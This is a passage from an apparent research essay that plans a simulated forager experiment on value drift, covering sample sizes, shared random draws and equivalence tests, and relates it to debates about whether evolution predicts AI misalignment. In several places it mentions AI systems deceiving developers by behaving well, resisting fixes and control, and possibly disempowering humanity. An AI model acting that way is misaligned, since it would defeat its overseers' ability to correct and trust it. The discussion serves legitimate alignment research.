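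Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warn in *How Many Random Seeds?* that a test's stated error rates can be wrong when the results don't meet its assumptions. An experimenter should therefore run the whole analysis many times on simulated data that resemble the expected results before choosing the number of pairs.

### Extra replays or extra authors

Once a recording exists, the experimenter can replay it to several clones and compare the author population with their average. With *k* clones per author, the variance of this difference is

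*A* + *Y*/*k*.

*Y* is the variance of drift among clones that received the same recording, and averaging *k* clones divides it by *k*. *A* is the variance, across author trajectories, of the gap between the author population's drift and the expected drift of its clones. With *n* authors and *k* replays of each, the variance of the average gap is (*A* + *Y*/*k*)/*n*, which can't fall below *A*/*n* however many replays there are. With one author and a thousand replays, the variance would still be at least *A*, and the experiment couldn't estimate *A*, because that requires several authors.

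The best *k* depends on costs. Suppose an author run costs *C* and a replay costs *c*. A fixed budget then pays for a number of authors proportional to 1/(*C* + *kc*), so the variance of the result is proportional to

(*A* + *Y*/*k*)(*C* + *kc*) = *AC* + *Yc* + *Akc* + *YC*/*k*.

Only the last two terms depend on *k*. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

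*k* = √(*YC* / *Ac*).

If the variances are equal and an author run uses four times the resources of a replay, the best choice is *k* = 2. The table shows this for a difference of half a standard deviation, with *ρ* = 0.5 and *A* = *Y* = σ²/2, before the small-sample correction. One replay uses 1 unit of resources.

| Replays per author (*k*) | Authors needed | Total replays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
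| 1 | 32 | 32 | 160 |
| 2 | 24 | 48 | 144 |
| 3 | 21 | 63 | 147 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 160 |
| 8 | 18 | 144 | 216 |

Even with unlimited replays, the experiment would need 16 author populations. Two and three replays require similar resources, so a rough estimate of the variances is enough.

An author run may take more work than a replay because the experimenter has to evolve its starting population and run the checks on its recording. If both take the same work and the variances are equal, one replay per author is best. In the two-taste example *Y* is twice *A*, so if an author run takes four times as much work as a replay, the formula gives 2.8 replays per author, or three in practice.

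Medical researchers face the same choice when they compare each patient with a disease to several people without it. *Application of the matched nested case-control design to the secondary analysis* notes that five controls per patient are only 4% more efficient than four. The formula above gives the same figure when *A* = *Y*, since the variance falls from 1.25*A* to 1.2*A*. *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case* (Katki, Berndt and colleagues, 2023) points out that the usual limit of four assumes a 5% significance level. Extra controls are more useful in studies that test thousands or millions of associations, which need far stricter levels. A forager experiment makes only a few comparisons, so the limit of four is reasonable.

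### What the Avida results suggest

Zaman and colleagues measured complexity instead of drift, but their results are the closest available basis for planning. Let *P* be the share of pairs, with one population from each group, in which the population from the more complex group scored higher, so that 0.5 means no difference. Assuming 50 runs per group, *P* is 1,908/2,500 = 0.76 for coevolving against replayed parasites and 1,529/2,500 = 0.61 for replayed parasites against none. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, these would be differences of about 1.0 and 0.4 standard deviations.

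*A Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Test for Latent Variables* gives a sample-size formula for this kind of comparison. For a two-sided test with equal groups, it becomes

*n* per group = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / 6(*P* − ½)².

The comparison with coevolving parasites needs about 19 populations per group, and the comparison with no parasites needs about 106. Fifty runs per group were plenty for the first but fewer than half of what the second needed. If the true value of *P* for the second comparison is 0.61, repeating it with 50 runs per group would give a significant result only about half the time.

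These numbers are approximate. Formulas of this type use the variance that would apply if the groups didn't differ (Happ, Bathke and Brunner, 2018, *Optimal sample size planning for the Wilcoxon‐Mann‐Whitney test*), so the result can be too high or too low when the groups do differ.

It would also be a mistake to plan for 19 in a forager experiment, because the effect may be smaller than the first one. Some of the gap between coevolving and replayed parasites may have come from parasites dying out earlier in the replays. Naqvi and colleagues recommend treating published effects as upper bounds in any case, because significant results are more likely to be published and tend to be overestimates.

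Zaman and colleagues used unpaired tests for these comparisons, even though each replay took its parasites from a particular coevolution run. If hosts in a coevolution run and its replay tended to reach similar complexity, a paired test would have been more sensitive. Their data are in a public archive, so it may be possible to calculate this correlation and use it as a first guess at *ρ*.

### Sharing random draws between runs

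In simulations, researchers can also reduce the variance of a difference between two runs by giving both the same random draws, a technique called common random numbers. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two runs' variances minus twice their covariance, so chance effects that are the same in both runs cancel out.

Starting both runs from the same seed doesn't achieve this for long if each run takes all its random numbers from a single list of its own. As in the simulated epidemic, the first extra draw in one run shifts all of that run's later draws. Buffalo and colleagues warn that the covariance can become negative, in which case sharing a seed makes the estimate less precise.

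*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes how to keep runs aligned by giving each type of decision its own list of random numbers, moving each list to a fixed place at every time step, and assigning each agent a position in the lists. Buffalo and colleagues' event labels also keep runs aligned, but without lists. The exact replay needs these labels too.

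Newborn agents complicate both methods. If the software numbers agents in order of birth, one extra birth changes the number, and so the luck, of every agent born later. Klein and colleagues use the parent's random draws to choose the newborn's position, so two newborns occasionally get the same position and share some luck. Buffalo and colleagues instead build a newborn's label from its parent's label and its place in the birth order. Numbering the foragers within each generation also works, because their generations have a fixed size. But forager 12 may then have different parents in the two runs, whereas labels based on parents would keep luck within families.

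A label must not contain anything the treatment changes, such as the number of recipes in the store. Otherwise a new recipe would change the foragers' random draws as well as their menus. To test the labels, the experimenter can add unused random draws to one of two otherwise identical runs. If the results change, the draws are not properly aligned.

The savings can be very large at first. Klein and colleagues simulated an HIV prevention programme with an initial population of 10,000 agents and compared aligned draws with a shared seed and a single list. About three years after the programme began to differ between the runs, aligned draws reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of roughly 75 for infections averted and 125 for deaths averted. At 50 years, the factors were only 1.4 and 1.6, because the programme had by then affected most agents. In another simulation of a treatment to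 prevent deaths in childbirth, the saving was 38-fold when the treatment covered 10% of women and threefold when it covered 90%. A forager experiment lasts for hundreds of generations and a recipe reaches everyone, so the savings will probably be closer to the smaller figures.

Chaos also limits the gain from sharing random draws between runs. *Importance Sampling for Pathwise Sensitivity of Stochastic Chaotic Systems* (2020) describes how the effect of a small change in a chaotic system can grow exponentially even when both runs receive the same random noise. Learning agents can behave similarly. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical neural networks diverge, though the effect faded quickly as training went on. Once two runs have fully diverged, their covariance is close to zero,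 and shared draws are no better than independent ones. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which studies a simulated economy of learning agents, finds that pairing helps most when results under the two conditions are strongly correlated across seeds. An experimenter should measure this correlation in a pilot.

The main yoked group must not reuse the author population's random draws. If draws are assigned by event label, a clone that received the same draws would replay the author population exactly, and the author-yoked difference would be zero no matter how many pairs were run. If draws are taken in order from a single list, a clone given the author's seed would match the author population only until the first skipped draw, so a programming detail would determine when their histories diverged. Sharing only some draws, such as those for mutations, would still remove from the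 comparison whatever part of the match between a population and its world comes from mutations.

Other comparisons can share draws safely. Clones that receive a recording can share their new draws with copies in the unchanged environment, because those draws did not affect the recording. In the shared test environment, every population can face the same random sequence of meals. The swapped comparison runs each set of draws in both worlds, which reduces its variance. In the two-taste example, its variance is two-thirds that of the ordinary author-clone comparison for the same number of author runs and replays.

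### When the difference is close to zero

If the difference between author and yoked populations is not significant, the experiment may have been too small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the smallest difference that would matter, using it as the bound in each direction, and testing whether the data rule out anything larger. This takes two one-sided tests, one for each bound. If both are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds, and the experimenter can treat the groups as equivalent for practical purposes.

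For bounds of ±Δ, 80% power and a true difference of exactly zero, the number of pairs is about

*n* = 8.56 × (variance of the paired difference) / Δ².

If the bounds are 0.2 standard deviations and *ρ* = 0.5, the experiment needs about 215 pairs. At this *ρ*, the paired difference has the same standard deviation as the drift of one population. The experiment would need 86 pairs if *ρ* were 0.8 and 429 if *ρ* were zero. These numbers assume that the true difference is zero. If it were 0.1 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 620 pairs at *ρ* = 0.5, because the true difference would be only 0.1 from the nearer bound.

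An experiment with 32 pairs, the number needed to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, can't show equivalence within 0.2 standard deviations. Its 90% interval would extend about 0.3 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so it would cross the equivalence bounds even if the estimate were exactly zero.

At the speed of Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, 32 pairs would take about a month on one graphics processor. Running 215 pairs would take six or seven months on one processor, or less than a month on eight.

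Where theory doesn't determine which effects are too small to matter, Lakens suggests setting the bounds at the smallest effect that researchers can reliably detect with the resources they have. With foragers, the experimenter can base the bounds on energy. In the two-taste example, 0.2 standard deviations is 47.5 units, slightly less than the 50 units that foragers lose through their five missed meals. An experimenter could reasonably decide that a difference smaller than that doesn't matter.

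With a large enough sample, a result can also differ significantly from zero and still lie within the bounds. Causing the change is then associated with a difference in drift, but one too small to matter by the experimenter's standard. If the interval includes both zero and one of the bounds, the result is inconclusive.

A finding of equivalence means little if neither group could have drifted. The experimenter should first check that clones drift more on the recordings than copies do in the unchanged environment, and that different author populations made noticeably different worlds. Plotting the individual differences also helps, since an average near zero may hide large differences in opposite directions.

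### Pilot, analysis plan and stopping rule

The experimenter should use a pilot to estimate how much results vary, not how large the effect is. If the pilot overestimated the difference by 40%, the experimenter would plan only half as many pairs as needed. Naqvi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of about 12 subjects per group for estimating variation.

For the foragers, 12 author populations with two clones each would be a sensible pilot. Half the average squared difference between the two clones estimates *Y*. The variance of the differences between each author and the average of its two clones, minus *Y*/2, gives *A*. The running times give *C* and *c*, so the experimenter can calculate *k* and the number of authors needed.

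The pilot's estimate of the variance will also be uncertain. With 12 normally distributed differences, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.71 to 1.70 times the estimate, so the number of pairs needed could be anything from half to nearly three times the number planned. Multiplying the estimated standard deviation by 1.25 would make it at least as large as the true value in about 80% of pilots, and would raise a plan of 32 pairs to 50.

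Before the first main run, the experimenter should publish a plan that fixes:

1. The main comparison. This should be author populations against re-seeded clones, using average drift under the recording in a stated set of generations. Results from the shared test environment come second.
2. The number of authors, the number of clones per author, and the list of random seeds.
3. The statistical test, its significance level and the bounds for equivalence.
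4. The reasons for rejecting a run, such as a failed exact replay. Someone who hasn't seen the drift scores should apply these rules.

If the plan has two main comparisons, for instance because it also compares clones with the unchanged environment, testing each at 2.5% keeps the overall false-positive rate to 5%. This raises the number of pairs needed from 32 to 39.

Publishing the seeds in advance matters because a simulation is easy to rerun. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* criticizes researchers for often reporting only the best few of several trials. A fixed list of seeds would make any missing runs obvious.

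The simplest stopping rule is to run the planned number of pairs and then analyse them once. An experimenter who instead tests after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first p-value below 5%, has about a 14% chance of a false positive. A design with one early look can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by testing at the 2.94% level both halfway through and at the end, and the full experiment then needs only about a tenth more pairs.

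The experimenter should wait for every pair in a batch to finish before testing the batch. Populations that invent many recipes may take longer to simulate, so analyzing only the pairs that finish first would tend to leave out the largest shifts.

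## What each result would say about the evolution argument

Once every pair has finished, the experimenter can compare the average drift of the author populations, their re-seeded clones, and copies that lived in the unchanged environment. The clones' average minus the copies' average is *m*, the extra drift from meeting the new conditions. The author populations' average minus the clones' average is *c*.

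In the two-taste example, a population drifts by 525 units of energy if it favours sweetness and has syrup, and by 50 units otherwise. These two values alone can produce all the main patterns, depending on which populations invent syrup. The unchanged copies drift by 50 in every row of the table.

| Which populations invent syrup | Author drift | Clone drift | Explanation this favours | What to rule out first |
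|---|---|---|---|---|
| The half that favour sweetness | 287.5 | 168.75 | Populations make worlds in which their own tastes mislead them | Recipes that reached the clones late or never |
| The half that favour fullness | 50 | 168.75 | Populations make worlds that suit them | Harm to the clones from a world that doesn't respond to them |
| A random half, whatever their tastes | 168.75 | 168.75 | The new conditions cause the drift, whoever made them | Too few pairs to detect a difference |
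| All of them, and all favour sweetness | 525 | 525 | The new conditions cause the drift, whoever made them | A fork so late that authors and clones could hardly differ |
| All of them, and all favour fullness | 50 | 50 | The inner reward still serves the outer objective | New foods that could not have tempted anyone |

Authors may drift more than their clones only because the replay is faulty. For example, if recipes reach the clones late, the clones have less syrup and so less opportunity to drift. Even with a perfect replay, a positive *c* doesn't show that causing a change affects drift by itself, since an identical copy with the same luck would drift exactly as far.

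The opposite result is also plausible. Foragers that rely on fullness might experiment more, because no food satisfies them straight away. They would invent syrup, find that it leaves them hungry and go back to fruit, while half of their clones would live on syrup. But the clones may also do worse because they can't learn from their own effects on the world. The experimenter can check this by letting part of that world respond to them.

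When both groups drift equally, *c* is zero, whether because chance decides who invents syrup or because every population loves sweetness. Unrelated populations can help tell these cases apart. If half of them favoured fullness, they would drift by 287.5 on average on recordings where the clones drift by 525.

Human history looks more like the case where everyone loves sweetness, because people liked sweet food long before anyone made ice cream. A copy of humanity from 100,000 years ago, given the same inventions at the same times, would probably have drifted about as far. So a *c* of zero would not refute the evolution argument. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases the argument as the claim that how a mind was selected or trained reveals little about what it will want in other conditions. This version doesn't depend on who changed the conditions, so it needs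 a positive *m* but not a positive *c*.

If neither group drifts, the experimenter should check that the populations meant to change their own environment did so, and that the estimate of the highest possible energy isn't too low. Drift may also have risen when syrup arrived, then fallen as selection strengthened the reward for fullness. Plotting drift by generation would show this rise and fall, which a single average at the end would hide.

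### Two predictions about self-made change

Agents that change their own world may widen the gap between their inner reward and the outer objective. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse*, lists ice cream, video games, social media, virtual friends and fentanyl, and suggests that they satisfy human drives more directly than what came before. People can resist such things (Byrnes, for example, does not want to take cocaine), but cultures with enough time and technology often seem to drift toward them.

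Foragers could do the same by searching. Suppose one new food in ten is sweeter than fruit, and foragers try 20 new foods and store only the sweeter ones, regardless of how much energy they contain. They would store two on average and have an 88% chance of storing at least one. If a change in the weather brought two new plants instead, the chance that at least one was sweeter than fruit would be 19%.

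However, the clones receive the same recipes, so this kind of search raises drift in both groups. It affects *c* only if populations search for different things. To measure its full effect, the experimenter needs another group of clones that receive the same number of recipes at the same times, but drawn at random from all those the simulation allows. If searching makes drift worse, clones on the real recordings should drift more than clones given random recipes.

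Niche construction theory gives a reason to expect the opposite. Laland and colleagues argue that organisms bias the selection they face by changing their surroundings in nonrandom ways. Biologists usually attribute a good fit between an organism and its environment to adaptation, but the organism may also have altered the environment. Some organisms live in otherwise inhospitable places by regulating the conditions there. Foragers might likewise store fruit for a lean season.

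A nonrandom change may still not be helpful. Seabird droppings turn island shrub into grassland, and Laland and colleagues say that this effect is not an adaptation. A beaver's dam presumably suits beavers because those that built bad dams left fewer descendants. Nothing similar happens in the basic forager experiment, because the whole population shares one store of recipes. A harmful recipe harms its inventor no more than anyone else, so selection can favour foragers that resist the recipe but not foragers that avoid inventing harmful ones. A fair test of this prediction would also include a version in which recipes pass only from parent to child.

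The speed of change may matter more than who causes it. Suppose that each new recipe adds *a* units of drift, that one arrives every *g* generations, and that selection removes a share *r* of the extra drift in each generation. In the long run, the extra drift averages

*a* / (*g* × *r*).

If each recipe adds 100 units of extra drift and selection removes 5% of the extra drift per generation, the extra drift averages 40 units with one recipe every 50 generations and 400 units with one every five. A population could therefore cope well with its own inventions when they are rare and badly when they are frequent. The formula assumes that resisting syrup doesn't help the foragers resist later sweets. If it does, they will drift less.

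### The premises of the evolution argument

Applied to AI, the evolution argument has five premises:

1. Selection gives agents drives that serve its objective under the conditions in which they evolved.
2. The same drives serve that objective badly when conditions change enough.
3. Capable agents keep changing their own conditions.
4. The outer process can't correct the agents in time.
5. AI training is similar enough for the same thing to happen.

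An experimenter who gives foragers a reward for sweetness assumes that selection works through imperfect drives. The experiment can test whether those drives fail in a changed environment, whether it matters that the agents caused the change, and how quickly selection corrects any failure. It can't test whether AI training is similar to evolution.

### Whether human drives have failed

In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky (2025) reply to the objection that humans still reproduce. They point out that sperm and egg banks pay donors, although people who wanted to spread their genes would pay the banks. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecules and prevents every illness. They expect many parents would be thrilled, which suggests that people care about having children rather than passing on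 DNA. In their view, humanity has accepted every technology that gave people more of what they like, so its drives will move further from genetic fitness as technology improves.

The experiment can test a version of this claim. If the claim holds for foragers, clones should drift more as their store of recipes grows. Offering foragers a very sweet food with no energy is roughly equivalent to the DNA treatment, because the food has the taste they like but doesn't help them survive or reproduce.

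In *Evolution Solved Alignment*, Cannell (2023) sees the same history as a success. If evolution's objective is something like the number of copies of human genes, Cannell estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape. On this view, it doesn't matter that people use condoms or rarely think about fitness, because success depends only on the total number of copies.

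Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Suppose that foragers invent a bland porridge with 100 units of energy per meal and a sweet cake with 20. They eat only the cake and, as before, miss five of their 100 meals. They gather 1,900 units, twice as many as in the wild, but they could have gathered 10,000 by eating porridge. Their drift, measured as the shortfall from the highest possible amount, therefore rises from 5% to 81%. Cannell would emphasise the doubled score, while Soares and Yudkowsky would emphasise the larger shortfall. The experimenter can report both, but can't determine which is the better guide to what people should want from AI.

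Readers of Cannell's essay also objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, not genes that raise the total. One commenter imagined a gene that slightly helps its carriers reproduce, while each copy slightly reduces reproduction across the whole species. Such a gene would spread to everyone, even if the species then died out. Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans have succeeded by any reasonable measure. In the forager experiment, the foragers that gather more energy than their neighbours become the parents, so selection acts only within a population, not between populations.

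Cannell's other evidence is that archaeologists have found no ruins left by intelligent species that stopped reproducing. Cannell concedes that humans could not have observed their own failure, which makes their survival weaker evidence. A simulation doesn't have this problem, because the experimenter sees both failed and successful populations. But testing whether invention tends to end in extinction would require a simulation in which populations can die out, like Kanagawa and Doya's.

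### Learning that keeps changing the world

Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev. Ev gives humans their drives, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago and then leaves them alone until 2025. Ev has designed many other species, and when one behaves unexpectedly, the usual cause is an outside change such as a colder climate. Occasionally the species caused the change itself, for example by digging holes that alter the soil over many generations. Humans surprise Ev more than any other species because they have changed their own conditions so much and so quickly.

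This claim is mainly about the size of the change, which a yoked experiment can't test because both populations receive the same change. Comparing the author populations' inventions with natural events in the simulation wouldn't help much either, since the experimenter decides how easy inventing is and how often the weather changes.

In Byrnes's account, humans changed so much because they can generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build on them without outside help. Each round gives people new options and new ways of thinking about what they want. Some people even alter their own drives, for instance by taking Ozempic to reduce hunger.

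Foragers can perform a simple version of this loop by trying foods, storing the ones they like and refining them. They gain new options but not new ideas, because sweetness means the same thing to them in every generation. Groups of language-model agents would be better for studying how new ideas affect drift.

Ev also never corrects anyone. To imitate this, the experimenter can switch off selection at the fork, so that each forager inherits its tastes without mutation from a randomly chosen parent. Comparing these populations with others that remain under selection would show how much selection normally reduces drift.

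The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly improve a great deal while its training to behave well stops working. Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, attributes the speed of human progress to a cause specific to evolution. When most animals die, everything they learned is lost, but humans began to pass on some of their learning through culture. If a brain makes two small updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than evolution. Pope argues that AI developers have no similar store of wasted learning to recover, since they already put most of their computing power into training a single large model.

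The store of recipes is the foragers' culture. An experimenter can test Pope's explanation in the simulation by emptying the store whenever a generation dies. If drift then stays low, passing on inventions is necessary for high drift among foragers. That result wouldn't show whether AI development has anything comparable.

Pope also argues that, because each person learns from birth, ancient and modern people are more like separate training runs on different data than like one trained system in an unfamiliar setting. The experimenter can test this by raising some foragers in the wild and then offering them syrup with their learning switched off, while raising others with syrup from birth. If only those raised with syrup prefer it, the drift comes from new learning, as Pope suggests. If both groups prefer it, habits formed in the wild are enough to mislead them in the new environment.

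In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz replies that AIs doing AI research and AIs producing their own training data are both close equivalents of culture. Pope had named both as ways that AI could still improve very quickly, but expected smaller jumps than culture gave humans. He thought it was riskier for AIs to refine their own training data than to do AI research, because the feedback could lead them away from human values.

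### Breeding instead of natural selection

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, but considers natural selection a weak analogy for training them. Christiano prefers to compare training to animal breeding because developers can shape it deliberately. In Christiano's view, people bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of them kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only far beyond current human abilities. Christiano also expects training to continue as AI systems gradually become more intelligent, so they never face one drastic change.

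This challenges the premise that the outer process can't correct agents in time. The forager experiment already has a breeder of sorts, because the experimenter chooses what counts as success, but it only adds up the energy foragers gain in whatever world they have made. A more active breeder could offer the foragers unfamiliar sweets every ten generations, before any forager invents such foods, and breed from those that don't eat them. In the formula, this lowers *a*, the drift that each new recipe adds. The experimenter could vary how often the breeder intervenes to find out how much correction it takes to keep up with a given rate of invention.

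The breeder must not know what the foragers will invent. Otherwise, the test would leave out the main difficulty, that agents may find options nobody thought to test. Soares and Yudkowsky expect this of AI systems that care about kindness the way people care about genetic fitness. Such systems might eventually invent something that is to kindness what birth control is to reproduction.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses dogs as its main example. Breeders selected dogs for good behaviour around people, and most breeds now rarely attack anyone unprompted. The essay concedes that a superintelligent dog might still replace humanity with owners it liked better. So successful breeding shows only that the animals behave well in the conditions and at the level of ability their breeders could check.

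Experiments with foragers can't test one important part of this dispute. Yudkowsky worries that a capable AI might behave well to deceive its developers, while Christiano thinks researchers can study that problem in advance. Foragers don't know they are being tested, so a breeder who succeeds with them might still fail with an AI that knows it is.

### Gradient descent and developers who can keep correcting

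Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter to reduce the network's error. Natural selection has far less direct control. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), also from the supplement by Soares and Yudkowsky, all the information that natural selection has accumulated about building a human has to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. Gradient descent can set billions or trillions of parameters individually.

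Both sides accept this difference but draw opposite conclusions from it. Soares and Yudkowsky think the small genome helped to make people kind. They argue that genes for being a genuine friend take up less space than complete instructions for when to fake friendship, so selection favoured genuine friendship. Gradient descent has room for many more patterns, so the pressure towards genuine friendship is weaker. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that finer control makes behaviour follow the training data more closely. They compare gradient descent to human learning, in which a child raised where everyone considers it wrong to lend money at interest will very likely come to agree.

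The foragers exaggerate the limits of natural selection, because they inherit only the strengths of two rewards. An experimenter could relax this limit by letting children also inherit a starting preference for each food, so that selection can act directly on what they eat. If drift falls as foragers inherit more, that would support Barnett and colleagues' view that finer control helps. This experiment wouldn't test the argument about friendship, since foragers have no one to deceive.

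Language models also start with an advantage over foragers, which have no concept of energy per lifetime. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that models learn early from a vast amount of human writing, so they have to understand what people mean by honesty and harmlessness. A model can understand these ideas without caring about them, but Carlsmith thinks learning them so early makes them more likely to shape its motives. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that developers, unlike natural selection, can hold their criterion constant.

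Developers can also intervene during and after training. Barnett and colleagues compare AI to cars and planes, which engineers made safer by fixing problems in one version after another. They say OpenAI's language models became much easier to control in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that fixes have to work before an AI can resist them, and that nobody can fully test them until it can. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, when AIs can resist control in some situations but not others.

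Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make the situation very different from Ev's, but doubts that the supervision will last. In January 2025, he wrote that people still had to do most of the selecting and building on ideas, because the AI systems then available could not do it for themselves to any significant degree. AI systems have become much more capable in the nearly two years since. If they come to run the whole loop themselves, people may no longer understand each new option in time to object. A forager experiment can show how drift depends on the delay between an invention and its correction, but not how long that delay will be for AI developers.

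### Agents that write their own data, tools and memories

AI systems already make parts of the environment they or their successors work in. The clearest example among tools is AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which Gemini language models propose changes to computer programs and automatic tests score them. Gonzales reports in *AI Isn't Just Writing Code, It's Evolving It* that AlphaEvolve made an important piece of the code for training Gemini models 23% faster. Gemini therefore helped change how its successors are trained. But faster code need not change the values a model learns. Pope similarly says that a network's design seems to affect its values much less than its training data does.

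Data is therefore a more likely route to drift. Alemohammad and colleagues (2026) found that the small Qwen model they trained improved most when it was trained on its own text, but they measured ability, not drift. If a model's own text suits what it has already learned, training on it might also strengthen the model's existing faults, but their results don't show whether it does.

The best evidence about memories comes from Menon and colleagues' 2026 study of a simulated stock trader, in which several models picked up another model's drift from its record. An agent's notes can therefore affect later agents without changing their weights. But the runs lasted only a few dozen steps, so errors had little time to accumulate.

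A company could combine all three by training new models on the work of agents that used tools and notes from earlier agents. This would resemble the foragers' store of recipes more closely than any of the three does alone. To test this combination, researchers could record everything that one group of agents adds to a shared archive, replay it to re-seeded copies, and periodically train each group on its own work. They should measure drift on tasks with a fixed goal and include a third group whose archive never changes.

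### Why a positive result would not give a size

If the experiment works perfectly and author populations drift more than their clones, this would show that agents with imperfect drives can make a world in which those drives mislead them. That would be a real finding, since niche construction theory gives reasons to expect the opposite. But the size of the effect would depend on choices the experimenter made, such as how much energy syrup contains, and nothing about AI determines which choice is right. In the two-taste example, *c* is 118.75 when syrup contains 5 units of energy. With 9 units, a population that lives on syrup drifts by 145 instead of 525, and *c* falls to 23.75.

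The same applies to the formula for extra drift. AI developers may correct faults much faster than selection does, which would make *r* larger. But AI agents may also produce new tools and data much faster than foragers invent recipes, which would make *g* smaller. Depending on the balance, drift in AI systems could be negligible or much worse than in foragers. To estimate the drift, researchers would have to measure both rates in AI systems.

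A positive result with foragers might not be strong evidence that AI systems will drift in this way. In a reply to Mowshowitz, Pope argues that an observation is evidence for a general cause only if it would be less likely without that cause. Pope thinks evolution's peculiarities would have produced the human outcome anyway, so by this argument the outcome is almost no evidence about AI.

The forager experiment has the same problem, because the experimenter gave the foragers a taste that syrup could exploit. Suppose a positive result has a 90% chance if AI systems will also drift in this way, and an 80% chance if they won't. Someone who starts out undecided should raise their probability that AI systems will drift only from 50% to 53%. A negative result would lower it to 33%, because it would be more surprising. An experiment on language-model agents could be more informative in both directions,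 because the experimenter would not have chosen their drives.
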